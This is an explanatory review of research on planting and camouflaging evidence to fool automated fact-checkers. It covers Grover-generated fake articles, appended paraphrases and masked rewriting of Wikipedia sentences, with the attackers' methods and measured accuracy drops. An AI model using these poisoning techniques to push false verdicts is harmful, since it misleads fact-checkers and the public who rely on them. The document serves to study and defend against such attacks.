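# Planted evidence in automated fact-checking: how rewritten or inserted sentences change a verdict

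## How an automated fact-checker reaches a verdict, and where planted evidence enters

Automated fact-checking uses software to compare a written claim with a body of documents and label the claim accordingly. Researchers in natural language processing took it up because false statements spread online faster than people can check them by hand. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, divide the work into four stages: the software picks out claims worth checking, retrieves evidence, predicts a verdict and, in some systems, writes a justification. An attacker can interfere by rewording the claim, and most research on fooling fact-checkers has studied this method. Liu and colleagues count 38 attacks on claims and only 13 on evidence. An attack on evidence changes what the software retrieves without altering the claim or the software itself.

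A fact-checker searches a collection of documents called its evidence repository, which may be a copy of Wikipedia, a set of scientific abstracts or the open web. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) point out that the standard tests of fact-checkers assume a repository of valid, factual text. They doubt that a system in real use could rely on this, since many claims worth checking concern recent events, and the reporting on those events may contain the same falsehood as the claim.

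### Three steps and three verdicts

Most experiments on planted evidence use FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 short claims checked against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote single-fact claims based on sentences from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia, then altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. In a separate round, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim and marked the sentences that justified the label.

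The annotators chose among three labels, which are also the verdicts a fact-checker gives. Supported means the evidence gives strong reason to believe the claim, Refuted means it gives strong reason to disbelieve it, and Not Enough Information (NEI) means the evidence leaves the claim open. Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to judge from the selected sentences rather than their own knowledge. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer seems to refute the claim that she is Canadian, but people can hold two citizenships, so annotators were to answer NEI unless they found more explicit evidence. The labels avoid the words "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting.

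The system that Thorne and colleagues built to go with the dataset works in three steps, and later systems have kept the outline.

1. **Find documents.** The software ranks the pages in the repository by their similarity to the claim and keeps the best five.
2. **Select sentences.** It ranks the sentences on those pages in the same way and again keeps five.
3. **Verify.** A separate model takes the claim together with the five sentences and outputs one of the three verdicts.

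The retriever does the ranking, and the verifier gives the verdict. In the 2018 system, the retriever compared words and word pairs, giving more weight to rare ones. The system gave the right label for 50.91% of test claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence. The team examined 961 of the system's errors, and in 58% of them the retriever had found no correct evidence.

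Later systems used different components. Both of the main early studies of evidence attacks targeted one of these systems, KGAT, which ranks sentences with the language model BERT. Its verifier is a graph neural network, a type of model that can relate the evidence sentences to one another as well as to the claim. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) measured KGAT's accuracy before any attack at 89.0% on Supported claims, 71.2% on Refuted ones and 72.4% on NEI. The verifier still receives at most five sentences, so an attacker only has to get planted evidence among those five, however much other evidence Wikipedia contains.

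### One claim through the pipeline

FEVER includes the false claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network. Abdelnabi and Fritz print it with a sentence of genuine evidence and an altered version of that sentence. The hypothetical run below shows how the steps would treat the claim and both sentences.

"Telemundo" is a rare word, so document search should easily find the network's page. The page's description of Telemundo as an American Spanish-language network shares several words with the claim, so it should rank near the top in sentence selection. The other four places go to whatever else looks relevant, perhaps sentences about the parent company or rival broadcasters. The verifier then returns Refuted because "English" in the claim conflicts with "Spanish" in the page's description.

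Now suppose someone has changed "Spanish" to "English" on the page. Document search runs as before. The altered sentence does at least as well as the original in sentence selection, because it shares one more word with the claim. The verifier receives a claim and a sentence that agree, so it returns Supported without any malfunction in the software.

If the attacker can only add text, the new sentence has to be in a document that the first step finds, and the second step then has to select it as one of its five sentences. The original sentence is still there and will probably be selected too, in which case the verifier receives two sentences that contradict each other.

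Both cases end in the same wrong verdict, but the verifier's role differs. A verifier judges a claim against the evidence it retrieves. When the original sentence is gone, Supported is the correct conclusion from that evidence, and a better reasoner would reach it too, so the error is in the repository. When both sentences are retrieved, Supported is hard to defend even from the text supplied, and the verifier would ideally give some sign of the conflict. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that verifiers look for any agreement with the claim and give little weight to disagreement, which would be unsurprising in models never trained on contradictory evidence. They offer this as a plausible explanation but did not test it directly.

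Contradictions can arise without an attacker. Thorne and colleagues found two Wikipedia pages that disagreed on whether Pakistan had the 41st or the 42nd largest economy. Such cases made up only about half a percent of the errors they examined.

### Planting and camouflaging

Planting means putting misleading evidence into the repository to move the verdict to one the attacker wants. In the Telemundo edit, for example, the attacker wants Supported and writes text that yields it. Camouflaging means altering relevant evidence so that the retriever no longer finds it, or so that it no longer settles the claim, and the usual result is NEI. Abdelnabi and Fritz, who introduced the distinction, describe camouflaging as a "smarter delete", and it need not involve any falsehood. In one of their examples, the claim gives the music producer Murda Beatz the wrong real name. The genuine evidence contains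 his actual name, but an automatic paraphrase keeps his profession and home town and drops the name. The paraphrase is accurate, but it can't be used to refute the claim.

Camouflaging and planting evidence also affect human reviewers differently. Automated fact-checkers usually display the sentences behind a verdict so that a journalist or reader can inspect them. That person finds nothing useful after camouflaging, but after planting they find a sentence that appears to confirm the falsehood, so the display meant as a safeguard may help to mislead them. Abdelnabi and Fritz raise this concern but leave experiments with human readers to later work.

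### Two cases from Wikipedia

Both early studies cite real manipulations of Wikipedia as a reason to take the threat seriously. The larger one took place on the Croatian edition. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed members of the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia communities. They describe how a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 until 2020. The group introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and reverted, blocked or banned editors who objected.

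One example is the entry on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that the Ustaše, the Croatian fascist movement, ran during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions described it as a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls of known denialists the same weight as the figures of professional historians. Two identical fact-checkers, one drawing evidence from the English edition and the other from the Croatian, could well follow their evidence correctly and still return opposite verdicts on the claim that Jasenovac was merely a labour camp.

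The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published an assessment of the affair in 2021 and called it "project capture". Smallbones (2021), who covered the assessment for Wikipedia's community newspaper in *Croatian Wikipedia*, notes that an outside expert wrote it anonymously and that its opinions are not necessarily the Foundation's. The expert partly blamed the division of closely related languages into separate editions, which left the Croatian edition with few editors and little variety among them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Serbian edition came out of the same division and, as Kharazian and colleagues stress, largely escaped capture.

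The other case is a medical edit that was rejected, although the research papers make it sound more successful. Abdelnabi and Fritz cite an edit that changed the description of a procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied", and Du and colleagues mention workers at a medical device company who edited articles in favour of treatments that used its products. Both rely on The Atlantic's *The Covert World of People Trying to Edit Wikipedia—for Pay* (2015). The procedure was kyphoplasty, in which doctors inflate a small balloon near a broken vertebra and fill the space with cement. In January 2013 an unidentified user tried to make the change. James Heilman, an emergency physician and one of Wikipedia's most active medical editors, rejected it because he thought existing research did not support it. He then traced the username to an employee of Medtronic, which sells kyphoplasty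 equipment, and their later correspondence confirmed the link.

The Signpost (2015), the same community newspaper, writes that Heilman "reverted" the changes, which suggests that the new text may have been on the page briefly before he removed it. Wikipedia's *Talk:Vertebral augmentation/Archive 2* records the argument that followed. Defenders of the procedure said newer analyses had settled the matter in its favour, and volunteer editors answered that the article had to reflect the published literature, which was still divided. When The Atlantic's article came out two years later, the page described the effectiveness of vertebroplasty, a related procedure, as "disputed".

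The kyphoplasty edit is good evidence that people with a commercial motive attempt this kind of rewording, and that they may change only one phrase. It does not show whether such edits survive. The Croatian case is the relevant one for that question, and the people who should have removed the bad text there had written it themselves.

### What the attacker can do and what the attacker knows

An attack that works with full control of Wikipedia may be useless to someone who can only publish a new page. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore describe the attacker's position in four parts, which are worth checking for any result in this field.

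An attack's target specifies whether the attacker plants evidence or camouflages existing evidence, and which verdict the attacker wants to change to which. A Refuted claim can be pushed to Supported or to Not Enough Info (NEI). Only planting applies to an NEI claim, because it has no relevant evidence to hide.

An attacker with add access can only put text beside the original evidence, while one with replace access can overwrite it. Camouflaging depends almost entirely on replace access, because leaving a fact out of a new sentence achieves little while the original sentence still states it. When Abdelnabi and Fritz replaced evidence with paraphrases that left out the crucial detail, accuracy on Supported claims fell from 89.0% to 51.0%, but it fell only to 88.8% when they added the same paraphrases and kept the originals. Planting works nearly as well with add access as with replace access.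 This makes it more worrying than camouflaging outside Wikipedia, where an attacker may be unable to change a newspaper's archive but can still publish elsewhere.

Another constraint is context preservation, which is how much of an evidence sentence's original information survives the manipulation. Changing the decisive words keeps some of that information, while writing a new sentence keeps none. The assumption is that moderators are less likely to notice a change that leaves most of a passage intact. Testing this would have required editing the live encyclopedia, which Abdelnabi and Fritz did not do.

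Attacks also differ in which models the attacker needs. Some need only a model that generates text. Others also need a retriever to find the sentences worth changing, or a verifier to test several versions and keep the most effective. The attacker uses their own retriever or verifier, trained to stand in for the victim's.

The remaining factor is how much the attacker knows about the victim system. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's most generous setting, the attacker has the victim's exact retriever but not its exact verifier. The attacker's verifier judges one sentence at a time, whereas the victim's weighs several together. Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested an attacker with an older, weaker retriever. When this attacker camouflaged evidence by swapping letters for near-identical characters, the victim's overall accuracy was 47%, compared with 45% when the attacker had the real retriever. Cutting the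 attacker's training data to a tenth changed results by about 3.5 percentage points at most. Keeping the model secret therefore protects very little on this benchmark. However, the attacker's training data still came from FEVER, and someone attacking a private system may not have data with the same claims and writing style.

### Two measures of success

Studies of planted evidence report results in one of two ways. Some report accuracy under attack, which is the share of claims the fact-checker still labels correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. Others report attack success rate, which is the share of targeted claims that receive exactly the verdict the attacker wanted.

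It is tempting to subtract one from 100 to get the other. With three verdicts this fails. Suppose an attacker targets 100 Refuted claims and wants Supported for all of them. Afterwards the system labels 40 Refuted, 45 Supported and 15 NEI. Accuracy under attack is 40% and the attack success rate is 45%. Had the system labelled 40 Refuted, 5 Supported and 55 NEI, accuracy would be the same 40%, with a success rate of 5%. In general, for a set of Refuted claims,

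attack success rate = 100% − accuracy under attack − share labelled NEI.

Accuracy therefore gives only an upper limit on the attacker's success rate, and the actual rate can be much lower. Camouflaging, for example, paraphrased evidence to leave out the crucial detail. This lowered accuracy a great deal, but about 84% of the changed verdicts became NEI, which is of little use to someone who wants the fact-checker to endorse a falsehood.

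The effect of an attack also depends on how accurate the system was before it. KGAT mislabels almost 29% of Refuted claims with no attacker present, so an accuracy of 40% under attack is a loss of about 31 points, not 60. A success rate may have the same problem, depending on whether the study counts claims that the system already got wrong in the attacker's favour. Accuracy and success rate can't be converted into each other without a full table of verdicts before and after the attack, so a ranking of attacks that mixes the two is meaningless.

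Like Du and colleagues, Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked KGAT and reported accuracy. The two baselines for Refuted claims are close, at 72.5% and 71.2% respectively, so readers can compare the results on those claims if they account for the amount of planted text.

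## Adding fabricated articles and sentences: the 2022 Stanford and EPFL experiments

Du and colleagues, from Stanford University and the Swiss technical university EPFL, published the earlier of the two studies in June 2022. Abdelnabi and Fritz published theirs that September. They knew of no other work on automated manipulation of evidence, and they used the earlier study's results as a baseline for their own attacks. The text generator and the fact-checkers date from 2019 to 2021, so the results come from an early generation of systems.

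The team planted evidence either by adding whole fabricated articles to the repository or by appending a sentence to articles already there. In both cases, they wanted to get a verdict of Supported for claims that should be labelled Refuted or NEI. They left claims that really are Supported out of the main experiments because they could not generate effective evidence against them.

### Ten articles for each claim

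The fabricated articles came from Grover, a language model that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built to study machine-written disinformation before it became common, as described in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). Given details of a news article, such as its headline and website, Grover writes the rest. Its developers trained it on 120 gigabytes of news, and the largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. When they asked people to rate the trustworthiness of articles on a three-point scale, propaganda written by humans averaged 2.19 and Grover's versions of it averaged 2.42. For ordinary news, readers still preferred the human originals.

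Du and colleagues used the 6,666 Refuted and 6,666 NEI claims in FEVER's development set. They gave Grover each claim as a headline, with Wikipedia as the publisher, and generated ten articles per claim. They split the articles into paragraphs to match the short Wikipedia introductions in the FEVER repository. This added 995,829 planted documents, about 75 per claim, to the roughly 5.4 million genuine ones. Abdelnabi and Fritz describe the attack as adding ten paragraphs, far fewer than these counts imply.

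The planted text did not always agree with the claim it was meant to support. One claim is that Starrcade, a professional wrestling event, was annual and began in 1988. According to the genuine evidence, the 1988 edition was the sixth, so the claim is wrong. Grover's article describes a monthly event that ran from 1988 to 2003, which matches the claim on the start date but contradicts it on the frequency. Even so, lay readers missed most of the planted sentences when the team asked them to pick out machine-written text.

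The FEVER systems find documents by looking up the names in a claim through Wikipedia's own search interface, which cannot return an article that Wikipedia does not have. Du and colleagues therefore simulated this step for the planted articles. They looked up the keywords of the claim and of the planted document, and counted the planted document as found if both searches led to any of the same Wikipedia pages. Under this rule, 87% of claims retrieved at least one planted document. The results therefore show what happens in sentence selection and verification after a planted article has been retrieved, but not how hard it would be to get one retrieved.

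### The three fact-checkers

The team chose three systems that ranked highly on FEVER and had public code. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network*, introduced KGAT. Its verifier pairs the claim with each of the five retrieved sentences, passes information between the pairs, and computes a separate verdict for each. It then takes a weighted average:

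P(verdict) = Σ P(verdict | sentence *p*, all five sentences) × P(sentence *p*)

The sum runs over the five sentences. The last term is the weight of sentence *p*, which KGAT computes from how closely the sentence's words match the claim's, and the five weights add up to one. The formula does not require a majority of the sentences to agree, so one that matches the claim much better than the other four can largely decide the verdict. A sentence written to agree with the claim is likely to match it well.

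Ye, Lin and colleagues introduced CorefBERT in *Coreferential Reasoning Learning for Language Representation* (2020). It is a version of BERT with extra training in recognising when two expressions refer to the same thing, such as a book's title and "the book". To check FEVER claims, they used it in KGAT in place of ordinary BERT. Two of the three systems therefore share most of their design and, unsurprisingly, fail in similar ways.

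MLA, short for multi-level attention, is more distinct. In *A Multi-Level Attention Model for Evidence-Based Fact Checking*, Kruengkrai, Yamagishi and Wang (2021) replaced the graph with a simpler network that compares words and sentences across all the evidence. They also added sentences from pages that look relevant but contain no evidence to the retriever's training examples, because a retriever in use has to sort through many such pages. They trained the verifier on a mixture of correct evidence and sentences that the retriever had picked, including its mistakes.

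### Effect on the verdicts

The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent, for the Grover articles. The second column of figures shows results when the verifier receives only one planted sentence, and the last shows results when the repository contains only planted articles.

| System and correct label | Clean evidence | One planted sentence | All planted articles added | Planted articles only |
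|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT, Refuted | 72.5 | 48.6 | 42.5 | 31.5 |
| KGAT, NEI | 69.0 | 19.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| CorefBERT, Refuted | 74.0 | 47.2 | 39.6 | 27.1 |
| CorefBERT, NEI | 72.1 | 22.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| MLA, Refuted | 78.7 | 73.0 | 71.8 | 29.8 |
| MLA, NEI | 73.1 | 48.8 | 31.9 | 28.3 |

The first planted sentence caused most of KGAT's loss on Refuted claims, 24 of the 30 points lost under the full attack. The loss from one planted sentence was nearly the same, 23.7 points, when the verifier read ten sentences instead of five. In every system, scores fell furthest on NEI claims, because these have no contrary evidence to offset the planted text.

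MLA lost only 7 points on Refuted claims under the full attack. But it did about as badly as the other two when the genuine evidence was gone, so it was not simply better at detecting false text.

Du and colleagues also found that many of CorefBERT's Refuted and NEI verdicts changed to Supported, while other changes were rare.

### Replacing planted sentences with random ones

Accuracy could also have fallen because the right evidence was missing, regardless of the planted text's content. The verifier reads only five sentences, so every planted sentence takes a place that genuine evidence might have filled.

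To test this, Du and colleagues took the planted sentences that KGAT had retrieved and replaced them with random sentences from the Wikipedia repository. The displaced evidence was still missing, but the text in its place no longer had anything to do with the claim. KGAT's loss on Refuted claims shrank from 30.1 points to 6.6, and its loss on NEI claims from 53.4 to 7.7. Displacement therefore explains only about a fifth of the loss on Refuted claims, and less on NEI claims. With a single random sentence, the loss on Refuted claims was 1.9 points. (The paper compares this with a loss of 28.87 points from a single planted sentence, but its main results give 23.87, so the larger number is probably a misprint.)

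The control rules out displacement as the main cause, but it doesn't show which feature of the planted text changed the verdict. Unlike a planted sentence, a random one neither supports the claim nor shares its subject, and either difference could explain the result. A better comparison would use sentences that resemble the claim without agreeing with it, and the team's other attack includes such a comparison.

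### Why MLA resisted the attack

The team also swapped the sentence retrievers of KGAT and MLA and repeated the full Grover attack. Accuracy under attack, in per cent, was as follows.

| Retriever | Verifier | Refuted claims | NEI claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT | KGAT | 42.5 | 15.6 |
| MLA | KGAT | 49.9 | 18.2 |
| KGAT | MLA | 23.4 | 30.2 |
| MLA | MLA | 71.8 | 31.9 |

KGAT's verifier gained 7 points on Refuted claims when it used sentences from MLA's retriever. The verifier had not changed, so the gain must come from retrieval. Planted sentences made up 50.1% of those MLA's retriever selected, compared with 62.5% for KGAT's. MLA's retriever was trained on irrelevant sentences from plausible pages, which may have helped, although the experiment does not test that directly.

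The reverse swap is harder to interpret. With KGAT's retriever, MLA's verifier fell from 71.8% to 23.4% on Refuted claims, well below KGAT's own verifier. The share of planted sentences rose by 12 points, which seems too little to cause a 48-point drop. Du and colleagues suggest that each verifier was adapted to the kind of evidence its own retriever supplies and does worse with anything else. They did not report how the mixed pairs perform on clean evidence, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the attack.

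Retrieval therefore explains some of MLA's resistance on Refuted claims, but probably not most of it, since KGAT's verifier stayed 22 points behind even with the better retriever. The choice of retriever made little difference on NEI claims, where MLA's verifier scored about 30% with either retriever and KGAT's stayed below 20%.

### Appending a sentence to an existing article

In the other attack, the team used a paraphrasing model called PEGASUS to reword the claim, then added the result to the end of articles relevant to the claim. For the claim that the musician Damon Albarn's debut album came out in 2011, one paraphrase changes "debut album" to "first album", and another replaces Albarn's name with "his".

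Du and colleagues call this Adversarial Modification because it changes an existing article, but every original sentence stays in place and the retriever can still select it. The Telemundo edit described earlier, by contrast, overwrote the sentence that refuted the claim. Appending a paraphrase requires only the ability to add text, as does publishing a Grover article. If the modified article already gave another date for Albarn's album, it would now contradict itself. In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues discuss the Grover attack among those that remove or alter genuine evidence, although it leaves all of that evidence in place.

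The two attacks differ in where the new text goes. The retriever has to find a fabricated article, whereas an appended sentence is on a page that it already finds. However, the attacker must be able to edit that page.

For comparison, the team appended sentences that looked like the claim but had a different meaning. They changed numbers, swapped words for their opposites or replaced names with similar ones, so that Albarn became "Stefan Blur" and the album's release year became 1822. The idea came from Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), which inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a question-answering test and reduced the average score of sixteen systems from 75% to 36%. Du and colleagues also appended the claim itself, word for word, as a ceiling for the attack, since no sentence can agree with a claim more completely.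 The table again gives accuracy in per cent.

| System and correct label | Clean evidence | Altered keywords | Paraphrase | Claim itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT, Refuted | 72.5 | 68.9 | 51.7 | 23.8 |
| KGAT, NEI | 69.0 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 0.02 |
| CorefBERT, Refuted | 74.0 | 66.5 | 36.7 | 7.9 |
| CorefBERT, NEI | 72.1 | 41.2 | 28.6 | 1.6 |
| MLA, Refuted | 78.7 | 81.8 | 70.6 | 46.0 |
| MLA, NEI | 73.1 | 40.0 | 34.9 | 4.4 |

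Unlike the random sentences, the altered sentences resemble the claim, but they don't support it. On Refuted claims, they lowered KGAT's score by less than 4 points, while the paraphrases lowered it by 21, so most of the paraphrases' effect came from agreeing with the claim. MLA's score on these claims even rose slightly with the altered sentences, perhaps because a different name or date counted as further evidence against the claim.

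The results for NEI claims are harder to interpret. The altered sentences lowered KGAT's accuracy more than the paraphrases did, even though a sentence about Stefan Blur in 1822 does not support a claim about Damon Albarn in 2011. The verifier may have answered Supported because the sentence resembled the claim, or Refuted because the details differed. Both answers count as errors, so some of the lost accuracy on NEI claims may reflect confusion rather than successful planting.

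With the claim itself appended, KGAT's accuracy on NEI claims dropped to 0.02%, or about one claim in 6,666. The paraphrases did much less damage than the claim itself, partly because they often lose details that tie the sentence to its subject. On Refuted claims, they did slightly more damage than Grover's articles to CorefBERT, less to KGAT and about the same to MLA, with far less text. Grover's articles were more effective on NEI claims in all three systems.

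Refuted claims held up better than NEI claims at the ceiling. Du and colleagues attribute this to the verifiers' language models, which learn facts about well-known people and places in training and may therefore be less likely to accept text that contradicts those facts. But the page may still contain the sentence that refutes the claim, and that alone could explain the difference. The repository of only planted articles is a fairer test. There, KGAT did twice as well on Refuted claims as on NEI claims, while MLA's two scores were almost equal. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that Grover's articles may have been less misleading for Refuted claims, so the evidence that built-in knowledge protects verifiers is fairly weak.

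### Seventy-four million news articles

The web already contains plenty of misinformation, so the team asked whether ordinary online text would do the same harm. They used Media Cloud, a tool for analysing online news, to collect English-language articles published since January 2018 that contained keywords from the FEVER claims. They collected 74,273,342 documents, about 75 times as many as Grover had generated.

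Adding crawled news articles had little effect on the verdicts. Across Refuted and NEI claims together, KGAT's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 67.1%, compared with 29.0% under the Grover attack, and CorefBERT's fell from 73.1% to 70.4%, compared with 28.6%. Document search retrieved at least one crawled article for 99% of claims, but the articles mostly failed at sentence selection, where their success rate was 17%, against 65% for Grover's text. Even when all the retrieved sentences came from the crawled news, accuracy fell less than it did with Grover's text.

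The experiment does not fully support Du and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic disinformation deceives fact-checkers more effectively than false content written by people. Nobody wrote the crawled articles to promote FEVER claims, and few people would have a reason to, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. For the claim about when Starrcade began, the crawled example is a report of how the wrestler Goldberg lost a match in 1998, which has no bearing on the start date. The experiment therefore compares text aimed at a particular claim with text that happens to share its keywords. A person who wrote ten articles in support of one claim might do as well as Grover or better. Grover's advantage is that it can write such articles cheaply for thousands of claims, including obscure ones.

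### Scientific and medical claims

SciFact, which Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fact or Fiction*, contains about 1,400 claims written by experts, with research abstracts as evidence. Its retrievers compare the text of the claim with that of the abstracts, so planted documents had to be retrieved through this comparison, without the matching rule used for FEVER. Du and colleagues generated Grover articles for 300 claims, this time in the style of a medical news site.

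All three systems tested got worse at labelling abstracts correctly. VeriSci, the system released with the dataset, fell from a score of 51.0 to 25.6; SciKGAT, which uses KGAT's verifier, fell from 58.0 to 37.5; and ParagraphJoint fell from 55.5 to 41.3. Grover had little scientific writing in its training data, and some of its output was close to nonsense, but the systems still retrieved such documents. One excerpt, about type II diabetes in India, includes a survey figure in the negative trillions.

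However, planted documents outnumbered genuine abstracts in the repository by more than four to one (21,963 to 5,183). The systems also became worse at selecting the right sentences, so planted text may have crowded out much of the real evidence. The team did not repeat the random-sentence control here, so it is unknown how much of the loss was due to crowding.

The remaining dataset, COVIDFact, comes from *COVID-Fact* (Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2021). They collected true claims from a moderated Reddit forum about COVID-19 and generated false ones automatically by changing an important word, such as "triggers" to "inhibits" in a claim about a vaccine and the immune response. Their baseline system retrieves evidence with Google Search. Its accuracy on 271 Refuted claims fell from 83.8% to 69.4% after Du and colleagues added ten Grover articles per claim.

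The attacked system's accuracy is only slightly above the 67.6% that Du and colleagues give for always guessing the majority label, but the two percentages refer to different sets of claims. The 67.6% is for the full test set, where the majority label is Refuted: Saakyan and colleagues report 274 Refuted and 130 Supported claims. Du and colleagues attacked only Refuted claims, so always guessing Refuted would be right for all of them.

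COVIDFact has no NEI label, so whenever the system misclassified a Refuted claim, it labelled the claim Supported. The share of false claims that it labelled Supported therefore rose from 16.2% to 30.6%.

### Copied claims and known wording

Grover sometimes copied the claim into its article, which makes the attack close to the ceiling test. Du and colleagues found that this happened for about 20% of claims and that the fact-checkers got those claims wrong more often. They say the copying does not affect their conclusions, and a rough calculation supports this for two of the systems. If copying had turned all of those claims from right to wrong, it would account for about 20 points of lost accuracy. KGAT lost 42 points across Refuted and NEI claims, and CorefBERT lost 44, so at least half of their losses came from other claims. MLA lost only 24 points, and copying could in principle explain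 most of that.

Grover also generated its articles from the exact sentence that the fact-checker would check. A real attacker would usually have to guess how someone else might phrase the claim, so the planted text would match it less closely. Du and colleagues did not measure how much this matters. Abdelnabi and Fritz later reworded claims after preparing their own planted evidence and found that their attacks worked about as well as they had with the original wording. But their paraphrases kept every name in the original claim, and Abdelnabi and Fritz did not repeat the test with Grover's articles.

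## Rewriting existing evidence to agree with a false claim

Du and colleagues planted text that a model had generated from the claim alone. Abdelnabi and Fritz also tried taking the evidence sentence that refutes a false claim and changing its decisive words until it agreed with the claim, which they call claim-aligned rewriting. The new sentence keeps the original's subject and some of its detail, so a retriever should find it easily.

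*Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification* (Shah, Schuster and Barzilay, 2019) introduced the technique as a way to keep Wikipedia up to date. Someone supplies a short statement of a new fact, and software revises the outdated sentence to match. One model hides the words that contradict the statement, and another fills the gaps. Neither step depends on whether the statement is true, so the same method can rewrite evidence to agree with a false claim.

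### Training on true claims

The obvious way to train a rewriting model is to show it a false claim, a real sentence that refutes it, and a version of that sentence that supports the claim. FEVER has no such rewritten versions, because its annotators matched false claims with real Wikipedia sentences and had no reason to write false evidence. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore regarded these examples as unavailable and adapted a method for the opposite task.

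*Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2021) describes a system that corrects false claims. A masker hides the words of the claim that matter most to the verdict, and a corrector fills the blanks using the evidence. During training, the corrector has to restore masked claims, so it learns to take the missing words from the evidence. When a claim is false, the evidence suggests different words from the ones the masker hid, so the output should be a correction. For example, the claim that France is in South America should become a claim that France is in Europe.

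Abdelnabi and Fritz swapped the two texts. Their masker hides words in the evidence, and their corrector, a language model called T5, fills the blanks while reading the claim. For a claim *c* and an evidence sentence *s*, the two steps are:

s′ = Mask(s)

s̃ = Corr(c, s′)

The corrector is trained only on Supported claims and their real evidence. In each example, the right way to fill the blanks is to restore the original sentence *s*, which agrees with the claim. The corrector therefore learns to write evidence that agrees with whatever claim it receives. In the attack, it receives a false claim and a masked version of a sentence that refuted the claim, and it fills the blanks in the same way.

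This only works if the masker removes the words that refute the claim. Otherwise, the finished sentence may still contradict it. Thorne and Vlachos had this problem with a claim that the film *Ghost* came out in 1994, where their masker hid almost everything except the wrong year. With retrieved evidence, their system corrected 20% to 40% of claims, depending on how they chose the words to hide in training and in use. Abdelnabi and Fritz thought rewriting evidence could be even harder, because evidence sentences are usually longer than claims.

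The missing training examples already existed in VitaminC, a dataset that Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) had released about a year and a half earlier with *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. For part of it, annotators edited sentences that refuted false FEVER claims so that they supported the claims instead. They did the reverse for true claims, and the two sets together contain 163,180 pairs of claims and sentences. The team also trained a model on VitaminC to revise sentences to agree with a given claim, and it succeeded 76% of the time, as measured by the team's own verifier. An attacker with this dataset would not need the workaround, so Abdelnabi and Fritz's results may understate how well rewriting can work.

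Newer language models may make the training unnecessary. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, Abdelnabi and Fritz list rewriting evidence to support a claim as one task an attacker could give ChatGPT, and they say the attacker's job has become easier since its release. They give no measurements of attacks that use ChatGPT.

### Choosing which words to hide

The attacker begins by using their own retriever to find the two sentences most relevant to the claim. The masker then gives each word in those sentences an importance score. In the main version of the attack, the score comes from the attacker's verifier:

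I(w) = P(correct verdict | s) − P(correct verdict | s with *w* hidden)

The correct verdict for a false claim is Refuted, so a word's importance is how much hiding it lowers the probability the verifier gives to Refuted. In an invented example, the verifier gives Refuted a probability of 0.95 for the full sentence about Telemundo. The probability drops to 0.30 with "Spanish" hidden, but only to 0.94 with "Comcast" hidden. "Spanish" therefore scores 0.65 and "Comcast" 0.01, so the masker hides "Spanish" first.

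The masker hides the 13 highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words), which can be a large part of a sentence. The evidence sentences in VitaminC, which also come from Wikipedia, have a median length of 26 words, according to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026). Shah and colleagues penalised their masker for every word it hid, and the version they used for rewriting hid about 26% of each sentence on average. Masking a fixed number of tokens, such as 13, is more likely to remove details unrelated to the claim, which the corrector then has to fill in without seeing the original words.

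The other version of the attack needs no verifier. It uses the retriever's relevance score *R* instead:

I(w) = R(s with *w* hidden, c)

Here a low score marks an important word, because the sentence looks less relevant without it. This scoring still resembles the verifier's formula. The relevance of the full sentence is the same whichever word the masker hides, so hiding the lowest-scoring words causes the largest drop in relevance.

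A retriever measures whether a sentence is about the same subject as the claim, whereas a verifier measures whether it supports or refutes the claim. A retriever may therefore give the most weight to words that the sentence shares with the claim, such as "television" in the Telemundo example, and little weight to "Spanish". Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that it may even favour shared words with little meaning, such as "is".

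The corrector can fill the same blanks in many ways, so both versions of the attack have a variant with candidate selection. Abdelnabi and Fritz generated 60 candidates and kept the one with the highest score:

verifier version: choose the s̃ with the highest P(Supported | s̃)

retriever version: choose the s̃ with the highest R(s̃, c)

Relevance measures agreement only indirectly, since a sentence can be highly relevant to a claim and still refute it. Abdelnabi and Fritz argue that this should rarely happen here, because the masker has already removed the contradicting words and the corrector has learned to write supporting ones.

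The masking step also explains why the method suits Refuted claims but not NEI claims. A sentence that refutes a claim contains words that contradict it, and hiding them changes the verdict. An NEI claim has no such sentence. For example, FEVER labels the claim that the actor Tilda Swinton is a vegan as NEI, and a sentence about her films contains no word about her diet to replace. Hiding any one word would leave the verdict at NEI, so the masker would have little basis for choosing which word to hide. The attacker has to generate a new sentence for these claims.

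### Telemundo and Juventus, word by word

The claim is that Telemundo is an English-language television network. The table shows every change the attack made to the original sentence.

| Original words | New words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| American Spanish | English | Makes the sentence support the claim, but also drops the network's nationality |
| terrestrial | (none) | Drops a detail about how the network broadcasts |
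| division NBCUniversal Telemundo | Television Group and Comcast | Changes the names of the companies through which Comcast owns the network |

Only the change from "Spanish" to "English" was necessary. The corrector also filled the blanks for the owners' names with plausible but different ones, because the claim does not mention the owners.

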